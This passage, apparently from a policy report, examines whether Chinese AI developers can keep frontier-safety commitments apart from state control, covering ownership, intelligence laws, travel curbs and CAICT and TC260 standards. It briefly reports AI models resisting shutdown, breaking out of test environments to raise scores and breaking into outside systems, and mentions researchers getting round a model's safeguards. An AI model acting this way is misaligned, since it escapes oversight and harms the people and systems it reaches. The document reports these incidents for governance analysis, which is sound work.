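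The Chinese figures who speak most directly about the dangers of AI tend not to run AI companies. Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* reports that Zhang Hongjiang, a venture capitalist, said in September that developers should put more of their effort into testing models and less into expanding what they can do. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, opposed a general slowdown but said that restrictions could target systems able to rewrite their own goals. In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree" on the risks. The executives who would have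 to keep any commitments may not share the experts' view.

### Dealings with foreign laboratories

An agreement between companies requires a working relationship, and Chinese and American developers have a poor one. Anthropic, citing national security, bans Chinese developers from using its products. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude model, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. The alleged purpose was distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic and MiniMax were both signatories to the Seoul commitments, which MiniMax had joined a year before the accusation.

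Contact with scientists is easier. Graylin and colleagues report that the main Chinese developers took part in technical workshops and international dialogues at the Shanghai conference, alongside universities, standards bodies and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Foreign evaluators can examine a model whose weights are public without the developer's cooperation, as NIST did with GLM-5.2. They would need that cooperation to test a model before release, when the results could still affect the decision to publish.

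Two appeals from American laboratories in 2026 gave Chinese companies a chance to say what they would accept. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) describes it as asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Hajdari's article on how China might react names no Chinese company that had responded, and no public response has surfaced since. This silence is weak evidence of indifference, because the signatories were addressing the American government and asked nothing of Chinese companies.

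The second appeal came in September, when Amodei called on developers to slow the pace of frontier AI, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI backed him. An engineer who had helped build DeepSeek's V4.1 models dismissed the proposal. He doubted that advanced AI would stay open and cheap if it were left to OpenAI and Anthropic. NDTV Profit, which relays his comment from Nikkei Asia, adds that Chinese developers released sixteen models in one month around that time.

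But Amodei had also asked for tighter curbs on Chinese developers so that the United States would keep its lead, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. Chinese companies were unlikely to accept those terms, and one that refused them might still accept a limit that applied equally to everyone. The bigger problem for the view that companies can speak for themselves is that the main responses came from the state, and the only one from the companies came from a sceptical engineer. The state-owned newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering".

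### Why only Zhipu signed in Seoul

Singer does not explain why Zhipu accepted the organisers' approach when other Chinese companies stayed away, so the reasons suggested here are guesses. Zhipu may have hoped to win business abroad, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because ByteDance already owned TikTok and had far more foreign customers to reassure. The larger companies had more to lose by displeasing officials, so they may have waited for a signal that a start-up could do without.

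It is also not established whether Zhipu sought or needed official approval. Those who think the companies can commit on their own can point out that Zhipu stayed on the list, that MiniMax and 01.AI joined it nine months later, and that both Zhipu and MiniMax later raised money in Hong Kong. If officials disapproved of the signature, they did not visibly punish anyone for it. But all of this is just as consistent with Zhipu having quietly cleared its signature with a ministry first. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months before the Seoul summit, so Zhipu's signature was in line with a position its government had already taken. A promise that Beijing disliked would be a much better test of whether a company can commit in its own right, and no Chinese developer is known to have made one.

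The December 2024 commitments share wording with the Seoul commitments, but CAICT drafted them, so the overlap shows that its researchers had read the earlier text. It doesn't show that seventeen companies had separately reached the same conclusions. Singer saw the December text as a possible step towards the Seoul commitments, and he explains the domestic version by saying that ideas last longer in China when they have Chinese roots. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments within weeks of his article, but the other leading Chinese developers have not followed.

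A supporter could also say that it matters little who wrote a promise, since a company that signs a standard contract can be held to terms it did not draft. This argument is good where the terms are clear, as they are on publishing a safety framework. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, but it also called compliance patchy around the world. Few people conclude from the Western failures that Western companies are unable to make commitments.

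Singer did not think the companies' commitments were enough by themselves. He counted MIIT's backing as a strength of the December text, because industry initiatives in China usually follow the government's priorities. In his account, companies' commitments could be in place before Washington and Beijing reached an agreement, but the Chinese commitments already relied on a ministry's support.

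## The view that the companies act for the state

People who hold the second view think the ministry behind the December 2024 commitments matters more than the companies. They argue that if officials can overrule a developer whenever they choose, a foreign laboratory that makes an agreement with Zhipu is in effect dealing with the Chinese government, and would do better to get the promise from the government itself.

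### The case as its holders put it

The US Department of Homeland Security relied on this reasoning in an order barring DeepSeek's products from civilian federal agencies, dated 24 July 2026 and published in October. The order describes DeepSeek as privately owned, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), but the department objects to the company keeping servers in China. Khaleej Times' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026) quotes the order as saying that the government there has "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders that give no reasons.

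In April 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned in its report *DeepSeek Unmasked* that the app sends Americans' data to China and that the model censors its answers to comply with Chinese law. Congress restricted the use of DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' systems in late 2025, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

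OpenAI made a similar case against Zhipu in June 2025. In its newsletter for readers in Washington, *Chinese Progress at the Front*, the company wrote that Zhipu has "strong links with China's government and state-owned entities". It cited more than $1.4 billion in state-backed investment, many government contracts, work on national AI standards and frequent meetings between Zhipu's leaders and officials, including Premier Li Qiang. It did not say how it had arrived at the $1.4 billion. OpenAI also wrote that Zhipu was helping to lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before American or European rivals arrived. OpenAI was one of those rivals and had its own programme for foreign governments, "OpenAI for Countries". Zhipu did not immediately respond, according to a Reuters report on the claims carried by Kitco (2025).

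Some analysts reach the same conclusion from company records. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, a newsletter article on DeepSeek's first funding round, advises the company's prospective business partners that "the effective counterparties are Liang and Beijing".

On this view, officials can control a company without giving it daily orders. A founder who needs permission to travel, a licence to launch a chatbot and state money for chips will probably consult officials before he promises a foreigner anything important, and he will drop the promise if they ask him to. The view is hard to refute because he may never receive a written instruction. It is also hard to confirm, because a company that agrees with its government behaves much like one that obeys it. The best available evidence is whether officials could use each means of control to influence a company's decisions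 about severe risks, and whether they are known to have done so.

### Zhipu on the US Entity List

The most serious official accusation against Zhipu is that it aids China's military. On 16 January 2025, eight months after the Seoul summit, the US Commerce Department put ten Zhipu companies on its Entity List, which restricts what listed foreign organisations may buy from American suppliers. The one-sentence reason given in the rule (Federal Register, 2025) is that these companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The rule names no contract, military customer or piece of research.

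Suppliers now need a licence to sell Zhipu anything that American export rules cover, and officials refuse applications by default. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes with the Treasury, decides which companies go on the Entity List. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

Zhipu responded that the decision to add it to the US entity list had no factual basis. According to Zhang (2025), in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*, the company said that it already had all the core technology it needed and that the listing would not significantly affect its business. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) interpreted the decision as a sign that Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government was "double-edged", and expected it to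 damage international cooperation.

If the accusation is true, Zhipu has helped the army, and American laboratories have good reason to be careful about what they share with it. But that help is little evidence of who decides whether Zhipu halts a dangerous model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accepted contracts from the US Defense Department in 2025, and they still set their own risk thresholds.

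### State money among the shareholders

A shareholder can influence a company by voting, by sitting on its board, or by deciding whether to invest again. OpenAI puts the total state-backed investment in Zhipu at $1.4 billion but does not say how many votes or board seats the money bought. The investors also vary. In March 2025 alone, investment firms belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu. According to OpenAI's newsletter, a fund of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, also joined a $400 million round, though nobody suggests that the Saudi government chooses which GLM models Zhipu releases.

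DeepSeek's finances are better documented because reporters closely followed its two funding rounds of 2026. The first closed in June and raised about 51 billion yuan, of which the founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed about 20 billion. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that leading the round would let him keep steering the company. Most other investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They received no votes and agreed not to sell for five years.

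The government-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund got better terms than the other outside investors. It invested directly in DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and can sell its stake at any time, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which relays a Reuters report that Reuters could not fully verify. The "only outside vote" in CIW's title refers to the fund's voting rights.

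The fund's vote is very small, however. It put in around $150 million, which would have bought roughly a quarter of one per cent of the company at the reported valuation of about 400 billion yuan. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that the fund had at one point planned to lead the round. With such a small stake, the fund cannot outvote Liang on anything, though the stake may entitle it to information and give officials a regular reason to contact the company.

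DeepSeek's second funding round raised 105.5 billion yuan. State investors supplied about 27% of the money, compared with 2% in June, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), which cites an article in The Information, an American technology publication. The investors included China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that "some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions" took part.

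These institutions have no votes either. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that, according to registry records from November, all 31 investors hold their shares through one platform, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. If state investors own 27% of that platform, their stake in DeepSeek is a little under 5%. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* adds that some state investors stayed out because of this structure, that DeepSeek hardly negotiated its terms, and that investors received limited information. A company under close state direction would not normally treat state investors this way.

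But a small stake can carry more power than its size suggests. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. The subsidiary held licences for ByteDance's domestic news and video apps, so the purchase gave the state a say in decisions about content. A similar arrangement at a model developer could let an official take part in board discussions about releasing a model. DeepSeek is also preparing to list in Shanghai. The listing will need approval from the exchange and the securities regulator, which may give officials more influence over the company this year than their shares do.

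No report describes a state investor in Zhipu or DeepSeek using its position to change a safety test, a threshold or a promise to foreigners.

### Party organisations inside the companies

The Communist Party's constitution requires any workplace with three or more party members to form a party organisation. Article 18 of the Company Law, as revised in 2023, requires companies to provide the conditions for that organisation's activities. Every large Chinese developer will therefore have a party organisation, whoever owns the company.

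The party organisation's powers depend on the type of company. Under the party constitution, the party committee of a state-owned enterprise such as China Mobile plays a leading role and discusses and decides major matters. In a private company, the party organisation is supposed to carry out party policy, guide and supervise the company in obeying the law, and lead the trade union and similar bodies, but the constitution does not give it the final decision on business matters.

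If a senior executive is also the company's party secretary, officials can pass on their wishes through that person without writing to the company. Party organisations do not publish their deliberations, so a foreign partner would rarely learn of such a message. No public account describes a party organisation at a Chinese AI company deciding how to test a model or whether to release it, and the formal rules for private companies do not require the company to consult it on these decisions.

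### Intelligence and data laws

Critics of Chinese technology companies cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law more than any other provision. In the 2018 amended text, it requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they know of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for the help they need.

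Defenders of the National Intelligence Law stress the words "in accordance with the law" and point out that Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Critics reply that these limits would matter only if a company could enforce them in an independent court. The critics' argument is stronger, because no Chinese company is known to have refused an intelligence request and won.

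Secrecy may be a bigger problem for a safety agreement than the duty to help. Suppose a Beijing developer has promised an American laboratory that it will report any model able to break into well-defended networks. Its testers find one, and an intelligence agency asks for a copy before the developer reports it. The developer would have to hand it over and could not explain to the Americans why it had not reported the model. The Homeland Security order treats the government's legal access as a risk, but no source documents an intelligence agency taking a frontier model or a safety report from a developer in this way.

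Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without approval from the Chinese authorities. If the consequences are serious, a company that breaks this rule can be fined up to five million yuan and may lose its business licence.

Article 36 restricts only giving data to foreign courts and law enforcement, so it does not stop Zhipu from sending its test results to Anthropic or to a British institute that tests models. Other rules might, such as those on state secrets or on exporting important data. Article 36 would matter if an agreement relied on foreign enforcement, for example if an American prosecutor demanded Zhipu's test records to find out whether it had lied about a model. There is no record of the authorities using the article to block an exchange on frontier safety,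 but Chinese developers have so far agreed to few exchanges that the authorities could block.

### The filing system for public chatbots

The CAC's filing system is the clearest example of the Chinese state's power to control developers' access to users. The 2023 regulation on generative AI requires a company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public to register it. Concordia AI's review of 2024 describes a process that resembles licensing.

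The company first carries out a security assessment, testing the model against a bank of questions. It gives regulators access to the model before launch so they can check the results themselves. The provincial and national cyberspace offices must both approve. Companies had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year.

The Chinese government already examines models before launch, so it has solved much of the practical problem of supervising developers. It has staff who receive the models, a procedure the companies know, and the power to refuse a launch. But the examination questions mainly cover content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. They come from a TC260 document of February 2024, which also mentions long-term risks such as deceptive behaviour, self-replication and misuse for cyberattacks, but does not make them the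 main focus of the assessment.

A model can therefore pass the filing and still be very capable of hacking hospital computer systems. The regulation also does not apply to technology that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so it is poorly suited to a developer that publishes weights mainly for users abroad.

The CAC also uses its powers for other purposes. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, relayed a Gizmodo report of September 2026 that the agency was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries on to Anthropic's Claude. The check put pressure on two leading developers, but it concerned where Chinese users' data had gone.

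### Limits on foreign travel

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. The Straits Times carried the report as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials had told some founders, researchers and executives that the rule applied to them. Some engineers already had to report their travel plans, but they did not always have to wait for permission. State-owned enterprises have long held their senior executives' passports. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg.

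The limits grew over the year. According to a second Bloomberg report, which InternetUA summarised in September, some executives' spouses and children now needed approval too, even for short trips. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) describes new exit rules that let the authorities stop engineers and founders from leaving, though this short article is weaker evidence than Bloomberg's reporting.

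Bloomberg's sources said a main aim was to protect technology. The background was the American company Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore. On 27 April 2026, China ordered the two companies to undo the deal, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). The Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during an investigation.

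Of all these controls, travel limits could do the most immediate harm to cooperation between companies. To compare cyberattack tests, engineers from two laboratories need to meet and discuss details they would not put in an email. If a DeepSeek engineer needs permission to fly to London, officials can end the cooperation by not answering the request. They could also approve the trip, and there are no reports of officials refusing anyone permission to attend an AI safety meeting.

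### Which part of the state

These powers give the Chinese government something close to a veto over a developer, and it has used them to control political content and prevent the loss of technology. No reported use involved telling a company to make, break or ignore a promise about severe risks. Export controls on models may come closer to that, because officials can use them to stop a release.

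Defenders of the companies can argue that a government preoccupied with censorship may have left frontier safety to the developers. Uren (2026), in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, supports this view for the present, writing that China's strict AI rules are there to protect the Party's control of information. But he expects officials to restrict releases once hackers use powerful open-weight models in ways that make the Party look bad. If he is right, the freedom developers now have to set their own thresholds is temporary, and a foreign laboratory should ask what will happen to its agreement when the new rules arrive.

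The state also includes several bodies with different aims. The CAC wants politically safe output, and MIIT wants a strong industry. A city that invests in Zhipu probably wants jobs and a good return, while the security services want to keep engineers and secrets in the country. Zhipu can follow one of these bodies while annoying another. For example, selling national AI systems in Southeast Asia suits a government that wants Chinese technology to spread, but may worry officials who fear it will leak.

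The disagreements have limits because the Party's leaders can settle them. When the leaders care enough about a matter, they can act even against companies that have left China. In the Manus case, they undid a company's sale to an American buyer after the company had already moved to Singapore. A safety agreement with an American laboratory could attract the same attention if officials came to see it as a way for Americans to inspect China's best models.

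The companies still have some independence, as some developers' resistance to state shareholders shows. The evidence fits the view that the companies make their own decisions until officials object. Their promises to foreigners would then hold only as long as officials allow, even if the promises don't say so.

### American companies and their government

American developers' promises also depend on what their government allows. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, days after Anthropic had released them. According to RANE, a risk intelligence firm, the decision followed a report by Amazon that researchers had got around Mythos 5's safeguards. Foreign customers could lose access that day, whatever their contracts with Anthropic promised.

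This intervention concerned frontier safety, and it is better documented than any similar use of the Chinese levers described above. If a company cannot make commitments because its government has the power to overrule it, then Anthropic cannot make them either. Few people who distrust Zhipu's signature would accept that conclusion.

The two governments also use voluntary promises in similar ways. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported. The December 2024 commitments in China have much the same standing but do not provide for outside auditors.

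The comparison is weaker when a company wants to refuse a government demand. American companies can take their government to court, even over intelligence work. In 2007 Yahoo refused an order to hand over users' communications and challenged it before the secret court that oversees such surveillance. Yahoo lost, and the public did not learn for years that it was the company involved, but judges heard its arguments and much of the record is now public.

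Chinese companies have used American courts too. Xiaomi sued after the Defense Department listed it as a Chinese military company in 2021, won an injunction, and came off the list within months. In June 2026 the department added 188 Chinese entities to the same list, and ETO notes that major companies denied military ties and threatened legal action. Chinese law also allows companies to sue government agencies, but not over acts of state such as defence and diplomacy, and the courts work under the Party's leadership. No Chinese AI developer is known to have sued over a travel limit or a failed filing.

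The press also affects what outsiders learn about each government's actions. News of the American order came out quickly, with a date, the names of the models and an explanation. Foreigners learned about the Chinese travel limits from anonymous sources, and neither the ministry nor the companies would discuss them. When Washington banned DeepSeek from its agencies, however, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said publicly that China opposes "the over-generalization of national security", according to TechRadar.

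The lack of documented state interference in Chinese companies' safety promises is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be in the United States. If the American government ordered Anthropic to stop exchanging test results with Zhipu, Zhipu would probably learn the reason from Anthropic or a newspaper. If the Chinese government gave Zhipu the same order, Anthropic might notice only that the results had stopped coming, and would have to guess whether Zhipu had lost interest or an official had intervened.

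## The view that state guidance can make the promises hold

The third view holds that the main strength of the December 2024 commitments is the ministry behind them. On this view, the state constrains Chinese developers but doesn't fully control them. They help officials write the promises, and officials can later make some of them compulsory. If a rival pulls ahead, a company can drop a private promise more easily than a rule, so a vague promise that later becomes a rule may be more useful than a precise one that stays voluntary.

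Singer argues that the AIIA's involvement could be a sign of coming regulation, as it has been before. If it is, the seventeen companies have signed a rough early version of rules they will later have to follow.

The companies have some influence over the guidance they receive. In its January 2026 report, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, for their guidance and support. TC260 brought in companies alongside research institutes to write the latest version of its framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

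### From a pledge to a rule

The process, as its supporters describe it, has four steps:

1. An AIIA working group led by CAICT officials drafts a pledge.
2. Companies sign it, which shows officials what the industry will accept.
3. CAICT turns the general promises into tests and technical standards.
4. A regulator, usually the CAC, writes parts of them into a binding rule or makes a test a condition of launching a product.

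If companies promise to keep their AI agents under human control, CAICT could write a test in which someone orders an agent to stop halfway through a task, and count how often it stops. A standard could set an acceptable failure rate, and the CAC could refuse to register any agent that exceeds it. A developer that ignored the promise would then lose the Chinese market, rather than just risk some embarrassment.

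State guidance already binds chatbot companies in practice, because the CAC's filing system takes its questions from a TC260 document that had no legal force of its own.

A rule might also help the people inside a company who want to keep its promise. CAICT notes that large companies usually place AI safety in a single business department, which struggles to coordinate the engineers, lawyers and IT staff elsewhere in the group. Such a department could more easily delay a launch if it could point to a test the regulator requires.

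### The pledge of 2019 and the rules that followed

Singer's evidence is a precedent from 2019 and 2020, when AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and produced the Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge (行业自律公约). He writes that these recommendations became the foundation for China's rules on deepfakes and on recommendation algorithms, which choose what an app shows each user. He does not name a clause in the rules that came from the recommendations.

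The texts do share some themes. In the draft pledge that the AIIA circulated in mid-2019, companies promised to avoid discrimination, make their systems easier to explain and protect privacy. The recommendation rules, in force since March 2022, are more concrete. A platform may not use what it knows about customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, and it must tell users that an algorithm is choosing for them and let them switch it off. Under the deepfake rules, in force since January 2023, a service that can alter faces or voices must label content that could mislead the public and remind its users to get the consent of anyone whose face or voice they alter.

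The toughest provisions, however, have no close counterpart in the pledge. Both sets of rules make companies file details with the CAC about algorithms that could sway public opinion. The recommendation rules also protect the pay and working hours of delivery couriers, and the deepfake rules require services to verify their users' real identities and to refute rumours.

Under the draft pledge, companies would ensure that people could supervise AI systems and promptly take them over, to avoid the harm of losing control. This promise would have mattered a great deal for frontier safety, but it did not become a rule. The recommendation rules do call for human intervention (人工干预), but this applies to front pages and trending lists, where platforms should show content in line with mainstream values.

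Matt Sheehan's research points to other origins for both sets of rules. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), he writes that the recommendation rules began with the Party's alarm at news apps such as ByteDance's Toutiao, where an algorithm rather than an editor picked the stories. Public anger at how hard delivery platforms pushed their couriers came later. The deepfake rules took the term "deep synthesis" from Tencent, which preferred a more neutral word. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Sheehan describes policymaking as a funnel in which real-world problems pass through Party ideology and a wide debate among scholars, think tanks and companies before reaching the ministries that write the text.

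The AIIA would be one participant in that debate, so "foundation" seems too strong, at least for the pledge itself. The working groups' other recommendations may have been more specific. They could also reach the drafters through MIIT, which issued both sets of rules jointly with the CAC and other agencies. The AIIA probably contributed themes and wording, while public scandals and the Party's worries about content did more to decide which of them became law.

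The recommendation rules came into force almost three years after the draft pledge, and the deepfake rules after about three and a half. At that pace, binding rules based on the December 2024 commitments would take effect between late 2027 and mid-2028, so their absence in late 2026 does not show that the process has failed.

### Standards and tests since December 2024

The most direct successor to the commitments is an industry standard on managing the risks of AI systems. CAICT is leading the work, and said in its January 2026 report that the standard will cover how a company organises its safety staff, runs its procedures and controls risks throughout a system's life. This is close to the first of the six commitments. But CAICT had only opened the project by then, and Chinese law makes all industry standards voluntary, so even the finished standard won't bind anyone until a regulator or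 customer requires it.

CAICT has made more progress on its tests. Its AI Safety Benchmark dates from 2024, the same year as the commitments, and at first covered mainly banned content, data security and social ethics. Concordia AI reports that version 2.0, released in February 2026, adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these areas, and it was unclear when it would test the rest.

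Such testing can identify risky models. In November 2025 CAICT published its assessment of fifteen open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* (2025). It rated two of them high risk and nine medium risk. When testers without expertise asked for attack code, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes.

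A foreign laboratory would want to know what happened to the two high-risk models. The December 2024 commitments do not require a company to take any specific action when its model is found to be high-risk. CAICT also usually omits model names from its results, which spares developers the embarrassment that might make them act.

### TC260's frameworks

The first version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate line of work, came out three months before the December 2024 commitments, so it cannot have grown out of them. It was also blunter about loss of control. According to The Straits Times, the framework said future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. CAICT's drafters could have built on this passage, but on loss of control the commitments contain only a promise to study "uncontrollable elements".

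In September 2025, TC260 released version 2.0, which added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". Sheehan and Singer found that it discussed catastrophic risks in more depth than the first version. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, called the new focus on human control a "major leap" in governance.

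Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", which are meant to determine the safety measures a system needs. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the level depends on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The last criterion comes closest to a Seoul-style threshold, because it concerns the model's capabilities. TC260 was already working on a national standard for grading AI applications, which could one day include a limit on dangerous capabilities.

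TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself and may develop faster than humans can foresee or control. A box describes models that refused to shut down, and others that broke out of their test environment and entered real systems to raise their scores. TC260 also admits that the developer of an open-source model cannot repair every copy. The committee still calls promoting innovation the "first priority".

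None of the three versions is law. In an interview with CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described version 3.0 as a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and said that following it could also win customers' trust. OhmyNews describes a longer process in which the framework leads to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and finally to changes in companies' own practice. Few of the warnings about frontier risks have progressed far through these stages.

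### AI agents as the best recent example

The rules on AI agents are moving faster. In early February 2026 thirteen companies signed the AIIA's commitments on agent safety. In May the CAC, the state planning agency and MIIT issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and, according to The Standard, requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents. By September China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI said would be the first of its kind in the world.

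This is roughly the order the third view predicts, but the commitments were not the only cause. OpenClaw, an agent program, spread quickly in China early in 2026, and MIIT's vulnerability database, the national cybersecurity response team and the Ministry of State Security all issued warnings about it. Concordia AI expected the episode to speed up work on standards considerably. As with the recommendation algorithms, an urgent public problem probably did more to make officials act than a pledge did.

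The documents since December 2024 differ a good deal in their legal force:

| Document | Frontier risks covered | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT's standard on risk management | None reported | Not finished by January 2026; voluntary |
| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | Deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse | No |
| TC260's frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | Loss of control, cyberattacks, other catastrophic risks | No |
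| Rules on AI companions, April 2026 | None; they concern effects on users | Yes |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Loss of control over agents | Sets requirements, but no penalties reported |
| National standard on agent safety | Unsafe behaviour by agents | Mandatory once issued; still a draft in September 2026 |

The revised Cybersecurity Law is binding, but its new clause on AI added no legal requirements, according to Concordia AI.

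### What the guidance leaves out

When officials turn promises into rules, they can also leave out the promises they don't want. CAICT's drafters left out the Seoul thresholds and the duty to halt, and later tests or standards can't make companies keep promises they were never asked to sign.

A November 2025 safety report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) ranks AI risks by how severe they are, how likely they are and how mature the technology is. CAICT gave medium-to-low priority to loss of control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks. It judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, as a medium priority, because they are already common, though less severe.

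This is a sensible way to allocate inspectors, but it works badly for risk thresholds, which must be set before a model becomes dangerous. If officials wait until the technology is mature, developers may publish a dangerous model's weights before anyone agrees on a limit.

CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. But the report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance. CAICT also acknowledged that Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks.

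TC260's first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025). The committee's priorities for 2026 include agents, companion services, safety guardrails and data protection. None of these is a capability limit at which a developer must stop.

### Whether stronger official language changes this

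Supporters of the third view can reply that CAICT's ranking is a year old and that officials have since become much more worried. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that month that the CAC had also flagged biological risks from AI. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesman promised on 15 September to continue work on laws and rules to keep AI safe and controllable.

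OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Under CAICT's own method, incidents like these should move loss of control up the ranking, because they make it more likely and show that the technology has matured.

The change in language matters more in China than it might elsewhere. In Sheehan's funnel, ideas have to fit the leaders' priorities before a ministry will act on them. After Xi's speech, an official who proposes a rule on human control can quote him. The speech also makes it harder for a developer to dismiss loss of control as a foreign obsession.

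But some of the new official language also serves other purposes. The Foreign Ministry spoke shortly before Xi was due to meet Trump, and it presented China as a champion of global governance. In a September article, the state security minister warned that American models posed a danger to China's infrastructure. Concern about what Anthropic's models could do to Chinese networks may lead China to improve its defences without limiting Zhipu's models.

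The stronger language has also had its clearest practical effect on agents, where officials can ask for permissions, human approval and a way to stop the program. A threshold for biological weapons, however, would have to apply to a model because of what it can do, even if nobody has built a product with it yet, and no binding Chinese rule or standard has gone that far. The reply to the objection is therefore convincing on loss of control over agents, but it is still mostly a prediction when applied to thresholds.

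A duty to halt may enter Chinese law by another route. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed that the State Council should be able to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies under strict conditions. He concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. However, a Foreign Ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on broader legislation. Zhou's proposal would provide the halt missing from the December 2024 commitments, but the government would decide when to use it.

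## Whether the companies have done what they promised

Whether the companies keep their promises matters to all three views, regardless of who is behind those promises. Eighteen Chinese companies published accounts of their safety work in July 2025, seven months after the first companies signed the December 2024 commitments. Zhipu had also promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but had not done so as of June 2026.

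There is little public evidence of whether the companies have kept their promises. SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for 3.6% of model releases by leading Chinese developers. Companies that signed the December 2024 commitments promised to red-team each model before release, but not to publish the results, so developers may have tested many of the other models without saying so publicly.

### The disclosures of July 2025

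The AIIA put the eighteen accounts on a public website. According to CAICT's January 2026 report, they contain 43 "typical practices" (典型实践), arranged under the six commitments. These cover topics such as safety team structure, risk management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures.

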